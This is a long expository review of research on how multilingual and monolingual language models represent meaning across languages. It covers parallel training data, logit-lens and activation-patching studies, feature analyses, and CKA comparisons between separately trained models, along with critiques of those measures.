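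The reasoning scores are weaker evidence of a shared space than they appear. Each question and its possible answers are in the same language, so a model that has read 60 billion tokens of German may be able to answer in German without drawing on English. Some scores were also so close to chance that they could not fall much further. On a yes-or-no test of whether two sentences mean the same, the models scored between 48 and 53 per cent in German, Spanish and French, with or without bilingual documents in their training data. The question-answering results are more informative because the model has to connect a question in one language to a passage in another, and it could still do so when the bilingual documents were removed. This kind of transfer is therefore better evidence than fluent translation that a model can learn a shared space from monolingual text.

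Shao and colleagues explain the split by what happens inside the models. They took 3,000 sentences and 2,000 single words with their translations, and checked how often each one's nearest neighbour in the other language was its translation.

| | all text | no bilingual documents |
|---|---|---|
| sentences, layer 6 | 60.6% | 55.9% |
| sentences, layer 12 | 93.7% | 92.5% |
| words, layer 6 | 40.7% | 19.7% |
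| words, layer 12 | 68.7% | 55.1% |

They suggest that separate texts are enough to match whole sentences, which is what understanding needs, but that a good translation also needs matches between individual words, which depend on parallel text. More than half of the words still matched at layer 12, though, so calling these matches "lost" would be too strong. Sentences are also easier to match than words, because a few recognisable words can be enough to pick out one sentence in 3,000. Names spelled the same in both languages may help too. Leino and Tiedemann suspected that such names were the reason even an untrained model gave translated sentences more similar embeddings than random pairs.

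Leino and Tiedemann's own experiment nonetheless supports the first half of this reading. They trained four models on English and Finnish, two very different languages, with translated pairs making up 0, 1, 2 or 5 per cent of the training text. A measure of correlation between the internal states for English sentences and their Finnish translations peaked at about 0.7 in all four models, though they did not test whether the models could translate. Even the training text without pairs contained some translations, because they did not remove incidental ones and gave every model some text from the translation collection to keep the subject matter comparable.

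*How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a document should appear next to its translation in the training data. One model received English documents, each joined to its French machine translation, and another received the same texts in random order. Their average language understanding scores never differed by more than 1.64 points, which again suggests that understanding does not depend on seeing a text beside its translation.

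One result suggests that parallel text can help understanding as well as translation. Qorib, Li and Ng (2025), in *Just Go Parallel*, found that a model did better on Indonesian common-sense questions when its training text had sentences next to their translations than when the same sentences were scattered. In Chinese, the two arrangements did about equally well. The difference between parallel text's effects on translation and on understanding is therefore probably one of degree.

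### When the translations run out

Qorib and colleagues mainly wanted to know when a model should see translations. They trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on up to 167 billion tokens of mostly English text, and varied where they put 4.5 billion tokens of Indonesian-English and Chinese-English sentence pairs. These are the BLEU scores with five examples in the prompt:

| | English to Indonesian | Indonesian to English | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
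|---|---|---|---|---|
| no added pairs | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| same sentences, scattered | 3.3 | 13.9 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| pairs at the start | 25.4 | 21.0 | 18.6 | 7.1 |
| pairs throughout | 31.8 | 33.7 | 23.2 | 12.5 |
| pairs at the end | 41.5 | 39.1 | 32.6 | 15.2 |

The scores for placing pairs at the start of training were measured when the model was translating at its best. After the pairs ran out and training continued on other text, the model completely lost its ability to translate.

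Qorib and colleagues' model may have stopped producing translations before it lost the connections between languages that it needed to make them. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar delay in a small model trained on English and French and then on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before the hundredth training step, but its internal states still differed between coherent and scrambled French sentences until later. If French text returned during that interval, the model recovered the language at once. The study did not test translation, however.

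When Qorib and colleagues added sentence pairs only from English to Indonesian, the model scored 44.2 in that direction and 0.07 in the other, without examples in the prompt. The model with no added pairs scored 1.5. If the first model translated through a shared space, we would expect it to have some ability to translate Indonesian into English. The pairs seem instead to have taught it a procedure for turning English into Indonesian. A high translation score can therefore overstate how much two languages share inside a model, and the collapse after the pairs run out can understate it.

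### How translation emerges during training

In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) tracked translation ability from the start of training. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine languages, including Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian, without deliberately adding translations. They saved the model 200 times over 37 billion tokens and had each saved version translate 100 words between every pair of languages.

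At first the model mostly copied either the word it was supposed to translate or one of the examples in the prompt, and such errors came to make up more than half of its answers. Copying is a reasonable start among related languages, since "ala" means "wing" in both Spanish and Italian, but it can also mislead. When asked for the French for "irrtümlich" (mistaken), the model copied the first letters and produced "irréparable". After about 11 billion tokens, it began to translate words that had no tokens in common with their translations, and copying declined. By the end it translated 32.1 per cent of the words correctly.

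The middle layers learned their part of the task earlier in training than the model's answers suggest. When Körner and colleagues combined the middle layers from halfway through training with the early and late layers of the finished model, the combined model reached 90 per cent of the finished model's accuracy.

The training text still contained incidental translations, from 0.24 per cent of sentences for Chinese and Indonesian to 1.61 per cent for English and Spanish. How often a word appeared near its translation, together with the frequencies of both words, explained only 8.7 per cent of the variation in when the model first got the pair right.

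That is hard to explain if a model picks up translations one word at a time from bilingual pages. In the toy example with "dog" and "milk", two known pairs were enough to fix the whole rotation. A few translations might similarly help a model match two whole vocabularies, including words that never occur on a bilingual page. This would explain why so little parallel text has such a large effect, but none of these experiments tested it.

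### What the remaining 9.8 points could rest on

Shao and colleagues' models still scored 9.8 on average when trained without bilingual documents. This is poor translation, but the models' ability to translate at all needs explaining, and there are several possible explanations.

The filter may have missed some translations. If the entropy formula uses natural logarithms, a document passes as monolingual when less than about 2 per cent of it is in the second language. A long English page that quotes and translates one French sentence could therefore be counted as monolingual.

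Translations could also have survived as separate documents, such as an English page and its French version elsewhere in the corpus. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the model that received documents and their translations in random order improved from 2.0 to 22.4 BLEU between English and French during training. However, that corpus consisted entirely of documents and their translations, which are much rarer in an ordinary web corpus.

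Shared spelling must account for some of the score. English, German, Spanish and French share an alphabet and many names, numerals and related words, so a model can get part of a sentence right by copying.

The most interesting possibility is that the model matched the languages by their structure. Such shared structure seems to exist, since Zhou and colleagues could match separately trained monolingual models with a rotation, although they needed translated sentences to find that rotation. Unsupervised translation algorithms do not need translated sentences, but they create their own pairs by back-translation, as in *Ensemble Self-Training for Unsupervised Machine Translation* (2026), and ordinary training does not include this step.

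A removal experiment with English and Chinese would help separate these explanations, because copying would help the model very little. In the closest experiment so far, Qorib and colleagues trained one model on Chinese text without its English translations. It scored 1.7 when translating into Chinese and 4.3 into English, but Chinese made up only about 1 per cent of its training text, so it may have learned too little Chinese.

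## What do multilingual models share internally across languages?

Translation scores are a poor guide to what two languages share inside a model. One model, for example, could translate into Indonesian but not out of it. Researchers therefore also examine a model's internal states. They decode a middle layer as if it were the last one, move a state from one prompt into another, or break states down into features. All three methods point to a good deal of sharing in the middle layers, but researchers disagree about whether the shared space is neutral between languages or is really an English space.

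### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

A model keeps a list of numbers h for each position in the text, and every layer adds to it. After the last layer, the model scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product u·h, where u is a vector stored for that token. The token's probability is proportional to e^(u·h). Because h has the same length in every layer, researchers can do the same calculation after an earlier layer to see which token would score highest if the model stopped there. They call this the logit lens because the scores are also called logits.

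*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applied the logit lens to Llama 2, a family of Meta models whose training text was 89.7 per cent English and 0.13 per cent Chinese. One prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur" (flower), which the model had to translate as "huā". In the first half of the layers, neither "huā" nor "flower" had a noticeable probability. The probability of "flower" then rose sharply, and "huā" overtook it only near the end. The pattern was the same for models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and also when the task was to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of that word rose alongside that of the English one.

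It is tempting to conclude that Llama 2 translates French into English and then English into Chinese. A toy example with three dimensions shows why that doesn't follow:

| | flower concept | English (+) or Chinese (−) | other information |
|---|---|---|---|
| vector for "flower" | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| vector for "huā" | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0 |
| state in a middle layer | 4 | 0 | 10 |

The scores are 3.6 for "flower" and 2.4 for "huā", so the logit lens makes "flower" about three times as probable. But the state has a zero in the language column, so it contains nothing specifically English. "Flower" scores higher because its vector is closer to the concept, which is plausible for a model trained on far more English than Chinese. The 10 in the last column affects neither score, but it could encode the instruction to answer in Chinese. If a later layer uses that instruction to change the zero to −5, the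 scores become 1.6 and 6.4, making "huā" more probable.

Llama 2 seems to work somewhat like this. Wendler and colleagues measured how closely the states in the largest model pointed towards the vocabulary's vectors. For most of the 80 layers, this measure was about 20 per cent of its value for a typical vocabulary vector, and it rose to 30 per cent only in the last ten, where Chinese overtook English. They concluded that the middle layers work with concepts that are biased towards English, not with English words. Llama 2 is now several generations old and the prompts were very simple, but the method's limits still apply. The logit lens shows which word a state is closest to, but not what else the state contains or whether later layers use any of it.

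### Moving a concept from one prompt to another

Activation patching tests whether later layers use a state. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy an internal state from the first run into the second, and see whether the output changes. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, did this with the smallest Llama 2, which has 32 layers. In their illustration, the first prompt asks for the German word for "book" in Italian and the second asks for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. They copied the state at the end of the first prompt into the same place in the second, one layer at a time:

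- Up to layer 11, the model still answered with the Chinese for "lemon".
- From layer 12 to layer 16, it answered "limone", the Italian for "lemon".
- In later layers, it answered "libro", the Italian for "book".

The model therefore settles which language to answer in before it settles what to say. This suggests that language and concept are separate, but it doesn't prove it. The model might instead hold a specifically German version of "book" and have a separate procedure for each pair of languages. To decide between these explanations, Dumas and colleagues averaged a concept over several languages:

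1. They wrote five prompts that all translate "book", from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian into Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean.
2. In each run they recorded the state at the last token of the word for "book", at a chosen layer and every later one.
3. They averaged the five states, layer by layer.
4. They ran the prompt that translates "lemon" from French into Chinese, but replaced the states at the French word with the averages.

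The model then gave the Chinese for "book", provided the replacement began in the first half of the layers. If each state is the sum of a concept part and a language part, the average is

z(book) + ⅕ · (z(German) + z(Dutch) + z(Chinese) + z(Spanish) + z(Russian))

so the concept survives and the language parts blur together. If the model had five inseparable versions of "book", the average would be a muddle and should work worse than a single state. Instead it worked better. Averaging over several prompts in the same two languages brought no such gain, so the improvement came from combining languages. Dumas and colleagues found the same in other models, including the Chinese model Qwen 1.5 and the deliberately multilingual Aya 23. When they inserted an averaged state into a prompt that asks for a definition, Llama 2 wrote a definition about as good as the one it gave for the word itself.

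This is strong evidence that later layers can use a concept without information about which language it came from, but it doesn't show that the concept is neutral between languages. If the model turned every word for "book" into something like the English word, the average of the five states would still be English, and the experiment would still succeed. The concepts tested were also simple. Dumas and colleagues mention the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, as the kind of word they did not test.

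### When sharing forms during training

*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) repeated this experiment on 26 saved versions of EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens, mainly in European languages. The study used 398 nouns, averaged each concept over up to 42 language pairs, and checked the whole word the model produced instead of only its first token.

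Körner and colleagues found little sign that a model learns each language separately and merges them later. Even early in training, inserting an averaged concept produced the right word about as often as ordinary translation did, or more often, for most language pairs. The first saved version of the model had seen about 48 billion tokens, little more than 1 per cent of the total.

Native speakers also sorted the model's errors. These answers were more often partly right than completely wrong, such as a more general word ("drink" for "liquor") or a related one ("dress" for "skirt"). A concept can thus reach roughly the right region of the space before the model can name it precisely. Rare words did worse, and in French and Spanish the model got the least frequent concepts wrong more often with the averaged state than without it.

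The manual check also shows that part of the gain from averaging comes from choosing a different sense of an ambiguous word, not from better translation. The French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". EuroLLM translated it as "avocado" without the averaged state but as "attorney" with it. Its translation of the Spanish "mañana" similarly changed from "morning" to "tomorrow". Few other languages have the same ambiguity, so averaging over many of them leaves the meaning they have in common.

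EuroLLM's training text included translations throughout, so the model can't show whether a shared space would form without them. In the last tenth of training, the developers replaced translations to and from English with translations among many languages, and accuracy rose, especially for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian. OLMo-2 is a better test because this 7-billion-parameter model's training corpus was meant to be English and contained other languages only by accident. Concepts averaged over non-English languages also worked in OLMo-2, and they worked better as training went on.

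### Breaking states into features

Patching replaces a whole state. Lindsey and colleagues aimed for a finer intervention when they examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They trained a substitute for part of the model, built from 30 million features of which only a few are active at a time, and traced how the features influenced one another. The computation had three parts: the operation (finding an opposite), the word it applies to, and the language of the answer. They then replaced each part in turn in the original model.

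| features replaced | replacement | answer |
|---|---|---|
| "opposite" | "synonym", from an English prompt | a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| "small" | "hot", from an English prompt | the opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| language of the prompt | another language | the opposite of "small" in the other language |

The features for "synonym" and "hot" taken from English prompts also worked in French and Chinese, which would be hard to explain if each language had its own circuit. The language-specific parts included features that respond to an opening quotation mark in a particular language and features that promote the answer in that language.

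The circuits were similar but not identical. Of the 27 features that Lindsey and colleagues grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only ten had enough influence to remain in the simplified diagrams for all three. To turn "opposite" into "synonym", they had to raise the new features to six times their normal strength. This shows that the features can control the answer, but not that the model normally relies on them that much. The method also doesn't explain attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a text, even though one important step in this circuit depends on it. The researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successful ones.

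A broader test did not depend on such cases. They took paragraphs on many subjects, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which features were active for each version. For each layer they computed

overlap = features active in both versions / features active in either version

If two translations of a paragraph each activate 100 features and share 60, the overlap is 60/140, or 0.43. Compared with unrelated paragraphs, overlap was low in the first and last layers and much higher in the middle. According to Anthropic, the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The increase was especially large for Chinese paired with English or French, which don't share an alphabet with it.

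Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the exact ratio may depend on how finely the features divide up each model's states. However, Peng and Søgaard (2024) support the general point with a different method in *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs*. They used linear maps to match the embeddings of corresponding concepts in different languages, and the matches were very good in larger models.

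### Is the shared space an English space?

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that the representation space multilingual models share across languages is closest to English. They had four models write sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and used the logit lens, which decodes a model's intermediate layers into words, to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared there. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71 per cent of words in Gemma 2, 69 per cent in Mixtral, 55 per cent in Llama 3.1 and 41 per cent in Aya 23, which was trained on the widest range of languages. English equivalents often appeared for nouns and verbs, but in Llama 3.1 and Aya 23 they seldom appeared for articles and prepositions.

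As the toy example illustrates, a word can surface in English without the state being English, so these figures are open to objection. The more important evidence comes from steering, which means adding a vector to the model's states to push its output towards a topic. For the topic of love, the vector could be v = h(love) − h(hate). Schut and colleagues found that vectors computed from English text steered French, German, Dutch and Mandarin output more successfully than vectors computed from text in the output language. They argue that the source language should make little difference in a universal space.

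This is a fair argument, but English text may instead give a cleaner estimate of the same shared direction because the models are strongest in English. Schut and colleagues also report that vectors for one topic were fairly similar across languages, and that a state halfway between those for an English and a Dutch statement of the same fact still produced the right answer. Both findings suggest a space shared by many languages, even if it favors English.

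If the space were English, English should also be the best source of concepts for patching. Körner and colleagues compared the non-English averages with states from a prompt in which EuroLLM copied an English word. When the answer had to be in English, the English states worked best at first. When it had to be in Chinese or Russian, the non-English averages worked equally well or better. The comparison somewhat favours the averages, because combining many language pairs removes ambiguities, while the English states come from a single pair. In OLMo-2, which was trained almost entirely on English text, the English states were generally better. The advantage of English seems to depend on how much of the training text is English.

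Harrasse, Draye and colleagues tested this directly in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025). They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, varying the share of English from 20 to 90 per cent. They then measured how evenly each feature's activity was spread across the five languages, with the same entropy formula used earlier to find bilingual documents. In the 12-layer models, the middle layers were the most multilingual at every share of English, and the features showed no systematic bias towards English. These models had only about 178 million parameters, so large models may behave differently.

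The experiment by Harrasse and colleagues also suggests why a model can perform better in English without working internally in English. When asked for the opposite of "men", the model trained on 90 per cent English data failed in Arabic because the Arabic prompt did not activate a group of features for men and women that most of the other languages activated. When the researchers activated this group artificially, the model answered correctly in Arabic, so it already had the features it needed.

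Lindsey and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses genuinely multilingual features but has English as its default output. The multilingual features for "large" connect more strongly and directly to English words, while other languages depend more on extra features of their own. Overall, the evidence favours a shared space with a bias towards English, rather than an English space into which the model translates everything. A model trained mostly on another language, such as Arabic, would provide a clearer test. If the bias comes from the training text, the logit lens should show Arabic words in that model's middle layers.

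### The geometry of a translation model

The most detailed description of such a space comes from *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, which examines a version of Meta's NLLB-200 with 600 million parameters. The study uses 101 basic concepts, such as "water", "night" and "we", in 135 languages, and treats the embedding of each word as a sum:

embedding = overall mean + concept + language + remainder

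Suppose embeddings have one dimension, with "water" and "fire" at 1 and 5 in English and at 4 and 8 in French. French "water" is then closer to English "fire" than to English "water". Subtracting each language's mean, 3 for English and 6 for French, puts "water" at −2 and "fire" at 2 in both languages. The match is never this exact in real embeddings, and the remainder is specific to one concept in one language. The table shows how much of the variation each part accounts for.

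| | concept | language | remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| words on their own | 44.7% | 25.7% | 29.6% |
| words inside an English sentence | 64.4% | 3.8% | 31.8% |

The first row is the fairer comparison, because the second comes from placing every word in the same English sentence, which makes the languages look more alike than they are. Even in the first row, the concept accounts for more of the variation than the language does. But a shared arrangement of concepts plus a fixed shift for each language leaves nearly a third of the variation unexplained. This remainder mixes noise with real differences in how languages use a word, and the decomposition can't separate them.

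Agreement between languages varies from concept to concept. The average cosine similarity between languages was 0.91 for "night" and 0.12 for "louse". Words for people averaged 0.77 and words for nature 0.72, but pronouns and words like "this" averaged only 0.45. Some languages have different words for "we" depending on whether the listener is included, so the English "we" has no exact counterpart in them. Similar spelling explained only about 1 per cent of the differences between concepts.

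The model also placed "bark" and "skin" fairly close together, as it did other pairs that many languages colexify, meaning that they use a single word for both. Pairs colexified in at least three language families had an average similarity of 0.37, compared with 0.29 for pairs that no recorded language colexifies. The difference hardly changed when the calculation left out the languages that use one word for both. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* interprets this as a universal human association. It could also be a side effect of using one model for 135 languages, because if some languages use one word for both concepts, the model may bring them together in all the others.

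NLLB-200 learned from translations, so the geometry of its representations shows that one space can serve many languages reasonably well, but not that training on ordinary text would produce one.

### What stays specific to a language

The first and last layers are the least shared in nearly all of these models. Early layers assemble words from tokens, which takes more work in some languages than in others. Harrasse and colleagues found that Arabic words were often split into small fragments that the first few layers had to reassemble, even though all five languages had contributed equally to the choice of tokens. Late layers produce words in a particular language. Harrasse and colleagues found a small number of features in these layers that were active on at least half of all tokens in one language. Replacing these with another language's features made words in that language more probable,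 but getting the right word usually took further adjustments.

Grammar is also less shared than vocabulary. Circuits for words like "the" remained largely specific to one language in Harrasse and colleagues' models, which fits the finding that such words seldom appear in English.

Sharing is also weaker between distant languages. Peng and Søgaard found that generalisation across languages worked best when the languages were typologically similar, meaning similar in structure, and that it worked better for abstract concepts than for concrete ones. The second finding seems to conflict with the results for NLLB-200, where words for people and nature matched best. But the group that matched worst there was pronouns and similar words, which are grammatical and not abstract in the way that "justice" is.

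As with the earlier word embeddings, distance is hard to separate from the amount of training text. In NLLB-200, the embeddings of 40 major national languages had an average cosine distance of 0.24 from those of all other languages, compared with 0.30 for 95 languages with fewer resources.

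## Do models trained on different languages arrive at the same structure?

Comparing two models trained separately, one on English and one on German, is a stricter test of shared structure than examining one multilingual model. The two models share no parameters or vocabulary, so nothing forces them to arrange their embeddings in the same way.

*Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (2019) reports an early version of this test on BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. The test used separate BERT models for English, French, German, Russian and Chinese, the kind that Zada and colleagues later used in their brain study. A rotation fitted on translations matched both words and sentences fairly well. Two languages were only slightly more alike inside one bilingual model than in two separate models, and the difference was smaller for distant languages.

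Sharing parameters mattered much more for transferring a skill from one language to the other. One bilingual model, trained on English examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another, got 68.3 per cent right in Chinese. When each language had its own embeddings and first six layers, accuracy fell to 34.4 per cent, which is about chance. A plausible reading is that separate training already produces similar arrangements, while shared parameters put them in the same coordinates.

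### A score for comparing two arrangements

Because separately trained models have no axes in common, centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities within each model. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, made the case for it. To compare an English and a German model:

1. Run n English sentences through one model and their translations through the other, and subtract each model's average embedding.
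2. For each model, fill a table with the dot product of every pair of sentences.
3. Treat each table as one long list of numbers and compute the cosine between the two lists.

If X and Y contain the embeddings, with one row per sentence, then

CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖)

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Rotating a space or enlarging it evenly leaves the score unchanged, but stretching some dimensions more than others does not. Kornblith and colleagues wanted it that way. They proved that a score which ignores such stretching gives the same result for all representations with at least as many independent dimensions as there are examples.

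An English model might place "It is raining", "It is snowing" and "The bank is closed" at 1, 1 and −2 on a line, while a German model places their translations at −1, −1 and 2. Multiplying the positions in pairs gives the same table for both models, so CKA is 1, even though no sentence has the same position as its translation. If each English sentence is instead paired with a wrong German one, the German positions in the new order are −1, 2 and −1. Multiplying the matching entries of the two tables and adding the results then gives 9 instead of 36, and CKA falls to 0.25. Mismatched pairs can score above 0, so a CKA value means little without a shuffled comparison like this one.

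### Nine languages, nine models

Zhou and colleagues applied CKA to Goldfish, a family of small single-language models. They used the models for English, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi, French, Russian, German and Japanese, each trained on about 1,000 megabytes of text, with the amount adjusted for how much text each language takes to express the same content. The average CKA across the 36 language pairs was 0.78, as reported earlier, compared with 0.17 when the sentences were mismatched.

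Across four collections of translated text, the match averaged 0.76 for sentences (0.18 when the translations were shuffled) and 0.36 for single words in context (0.03 when shuffled). The drop for shuffled sentences may not come entirely from meaning, because shuffling also separates long sentences from their long translations.

Stray English in the training text is unlikely to explain the scores, since it amounts to at most about one megabyte per model. The scores also rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. English paired with Tagalog, Swahili, Uzbek or Amharic scored 0.39 to 0.58 above the shuffled level, though the corpora for those four languages contain more foreign text.

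Scores tended to be lower for languages that were further apart. Of the measures Zhou and colleagues tried, difference in sentence structure best predicted the score, with a rank correlation of −0.64. Geographical distance (−0.44), a more distant family relationship (−0.37) and how poorly the models had learned their languages (−0.43) also predicted lower scores. The distance measures are correlated with one another, so these figures can't show that grammar is the cause.

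The size of the effect is also uncertain. The scores given earlier for Chinese and Arabic (0.64) and for English and German (0.82) come from the paper's main text, but its full table for the same test has 0.77 and 0.85. In that table, all 36 scores for translations lie between 0.76 and 0.86, with an average of 0.80, while shuffled pairs average 0.24. Chinese and Japanese, which belong to different families but have been in contact for centuries, score 0.83, the highest score for either language.

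Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with five larger models from different research groups, one each for English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. Scores for the ten pairs ranged from 0.61 for Chinese and Polish to 0.84 for English and Portuguese, and averaged 0.71, compared with 0.18 when shuffled. One team's design choices therefore can't explain the result, although the check for foreign text covered only the Goldfish models.

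### From a score to a map

A high CKA implies that some map between the spaces should work, but doesn't supply one. Zhou and colleagues fitted a rotation with the Procrustes method on about 4,000 translated sentence pairs and tested it on about 1,000 others. For 88.7 per cent of the test sentences, the nearest embedding in the other language was the right translation. Without the rotation, the figure was 0.2 per cent. When the candidates also included the sentences used for fitting, which made the pool about five times as large, accuracy fell to 77.5 per cent.

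Maps more flexible than a rotation did worse. A map that could also stretch and shift the space found 81.4 per cent of the translations in the smaller pool, and a small neural network found 80.9 per cent. Both brought the embeddings closer to their targets on average, but distorted the angles that determine which neighbour is nearest. Plain rotations had also worked best for the earlier word embeddings.

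The two spaces are similar in shape but far from identical. In four pairs that Zhou and colleagues examined closely, the errors left after rotation were 79 to 93 per cent as large as the target embeddings. Most of this error was in directions along which the target sentences hardly vary, so the spaces match well on the main differences between sentences but poorly on the fine ones.

This result shows that separately trained models have similar arrangements. Because the rotation depends on translations, the result does not show that anyone could match German sentences to English ones from the models alone, a harder problem that Zhou and colleagues did not attempt.

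### Moving a fact between models

A rotation that matches sentences might still be useless to the receiving model. To check, Zhou and colleagues used activation patching, this time between two models instead of two prompts:

1. The English model reads "The capital of France is", and the researchers record its state at "France".
2. The German model reads the same sentence in German, but about another country.
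3. The researchers replace the German model's state at the country's name with the rotated English state, from a chosen layer to the last.
4. They count a success if the German word for Paris becomes more probable.

The 30 countries gave 870 combinations for each target language. The rotated English states succeeded in 66 to 85 per cent of cases across French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. Replacement states taken from the target model itself succeeded in 76 to 98 per cent, which is a practical ceiling. Random states with the same average and spread succeeded about half the time, and English states without the rotation did worse.

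The same rotations also worked for other kinds of fact. These are the success rates from English to German:

| | state from the German model | rotated English state | random state |
|---|---|---|---|
| capital of a country | 97.6% | 79.7% | 48.5% |
| country of a city | 96.2% | 74.7% | 43.3% |
| continent of a country | 87.9% | 53.3% | 5.3% |
| city of a landmark | 76.7% | 60.7% | 38.9% |
| author of a work | 54.5% | 47.0% | 17.4% |

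This is stronger evidence than the CKA scores. The researchers fitted the rotations on whole sentences, not on facts or single words, and the German model could still use the result. But Zhou and colleagues overstate their findings when they write that patching flips the prediction. They count a patch as successful if the new answer becomes more probable, even if it remains less probable than the original one. They also chose the starting layer for each target language based on how well it worked, which favours the method. With the fixed starting layer used in the table, the German figure for capitals is 79.7 per cent instead of 85.

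The abstract of *Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?*, which seems to describe an earlier stage of the same project, reports that states from one language's model steered another's in the right direction without any learned map. In the later experiments, unrotated states tended to push the model the wrong way. This discrepancy remains unexplained, but the later result is easier to believe, since models with unrelated axes should not be able to use each other's states directly.

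### What a second language does to English

If every language led to exactly the same structure, learning a second language would not change how a model represents English concepts. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos tested this with 40 small models that had the same design, vocabulary and source of English text. Some learned only English, while the others also learned Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German.

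To compare two models, the researchers fitted a rotation on 3,000 common English words. They then looked at 1,000 other English concepts and 50 contrasts, such as white and red or sacred and secular. In each model, let u be the vector of length 1 that points from one end of a contrast to the other. The position of a concept x on that contrast is x·u, and the disagreement between models a and b is

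D = average over all concepts of |xₐ·uₐ − x_b·u_b|

If "wedding dress" is at 3 on the contrast in one model and at 5 in the other, it contributes 2 to the average. Even identically trained models differ, because each starts from different random values, set by a number called the seed. The researchers therefore subtracted the average disagreement between English-only models with different seeds, so any remaining disagreement is beyond what chance in training produces.

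A bilingual model could differ from an English-only one because it was trained on less English, for longer, or on different English documents, so the researchers made four comparisons. The last column shows the median excess divided by the disagreement between seeds. That disagreement was 2.26 for the shorter English-only training and 3.20 for the longer.

| the two models had the same | English documents | median excess | relative to seeds |
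|---|---|---|---|
| amount of English | shared | 0.16 | 7% |
| amount of English | separate | 0.18 | 8% |
| total training | shared | 0.53 | 17% |
| total training | separate | 0.32 | 10% |

The excess was positive in all 32 comparisons and, on average, largest in the middle layers. But it was small compared with the disagreement between seeds. Each baseline used only three pairs of English-only models, and each bilingual condition had a single seed. The comparisons also can't fully isolate the effect of the second language, because a bilingual model must have either more training in total or less English. Disagreement between seeds grew with longer training, so some of the 0.16 and 0.18 could come from the extra training alone.

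The researchers also tested 100 common physical words, including body parts, which should differ little between cultures. In the comparisons with shared documents, these words had a mean excess of 0.483, compared with 0.386 for the main concepts, which include values, kinship, religion and food. The shift therefore looks like a general rearrangement, perhaps because two languages compete for the same parameters, and can't be read as one culture's associations entering English. The study did not test whether the shift changes what the models write.

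### Do the scores survive calibration?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways similarity scores can rise without any real similarity. Models whose embeddings have more dimensions get higher CKA scores by chance. For unrelated representations with d dimensions and n examples, the chance level grows roughly with d/n. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so reporting only the best pair also inflates the score.

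Their remedy is to shuffle the pairing many times and repeat the whole analysis each time, including the choice of the best layers. If τ is the level that only 5 per cent of shuffled scores exceed and s is the real score, then the calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or 0 if s is below τ. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 images with captions. These models had provided evidence for the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that increasingly capable models converge on one representation of the world. Before calibration, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the capability of the language model. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size.

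Agreement on near neighbours held up much better after calibration. For each image and its caption, the researchers found the ten nearest neighbours in each model and computed the share that both models had in common. By chance, this share would be 10/1,023, or about 1 per cent. The correlation between this share and capability stayed near 0.85 after calibration.

However, the important distinction may be between which items are close and how close they are, rather than between near and far. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, point out that CKA compares how similar items are, while neighbour agreement compares only which items are close. They therefore linked all the items in each model by the network with the shortest total length, and counted the links that both networks contained. This measure covers the whole space but does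 not compare distances. The agreement it found remained after calibration for all 204 pairs and generally rose with capability. When the researchers also required the lengths of shared links to match closely, most of the agreement disappeared, both among neighbours and across the whole space.

Neighbour agreement rises with language ability, but according to *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), this trend weakens when the test set is much larger than 1,024 items. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes at least part of this to scale. With more items, an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer together, so two models have to agree on finer distinctions. The drop from 88.7 to 77.5 per cent in the larger pool of sentences may have a similar cause.

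This critique applies most directly to the CKA scores of Zhou and colleagues, but it weakens them less than it weakened the results for vision models. Zhou and colleagues had a shuffled control, and they compared models at the same layer instead of searching for the best pair. If τ were close to their shuffled average of 0.17, the score of 0.78 would fall to about 0.73. The nine main models also have the same width, so width can't explain why some language pairs score higher than others. The claim that similarity grows with model size is more vulnerable to the critique, because the models trained on 5 and 10 megabytes were smaller than the rest. The retrieval and patching results don't depend on CKA.

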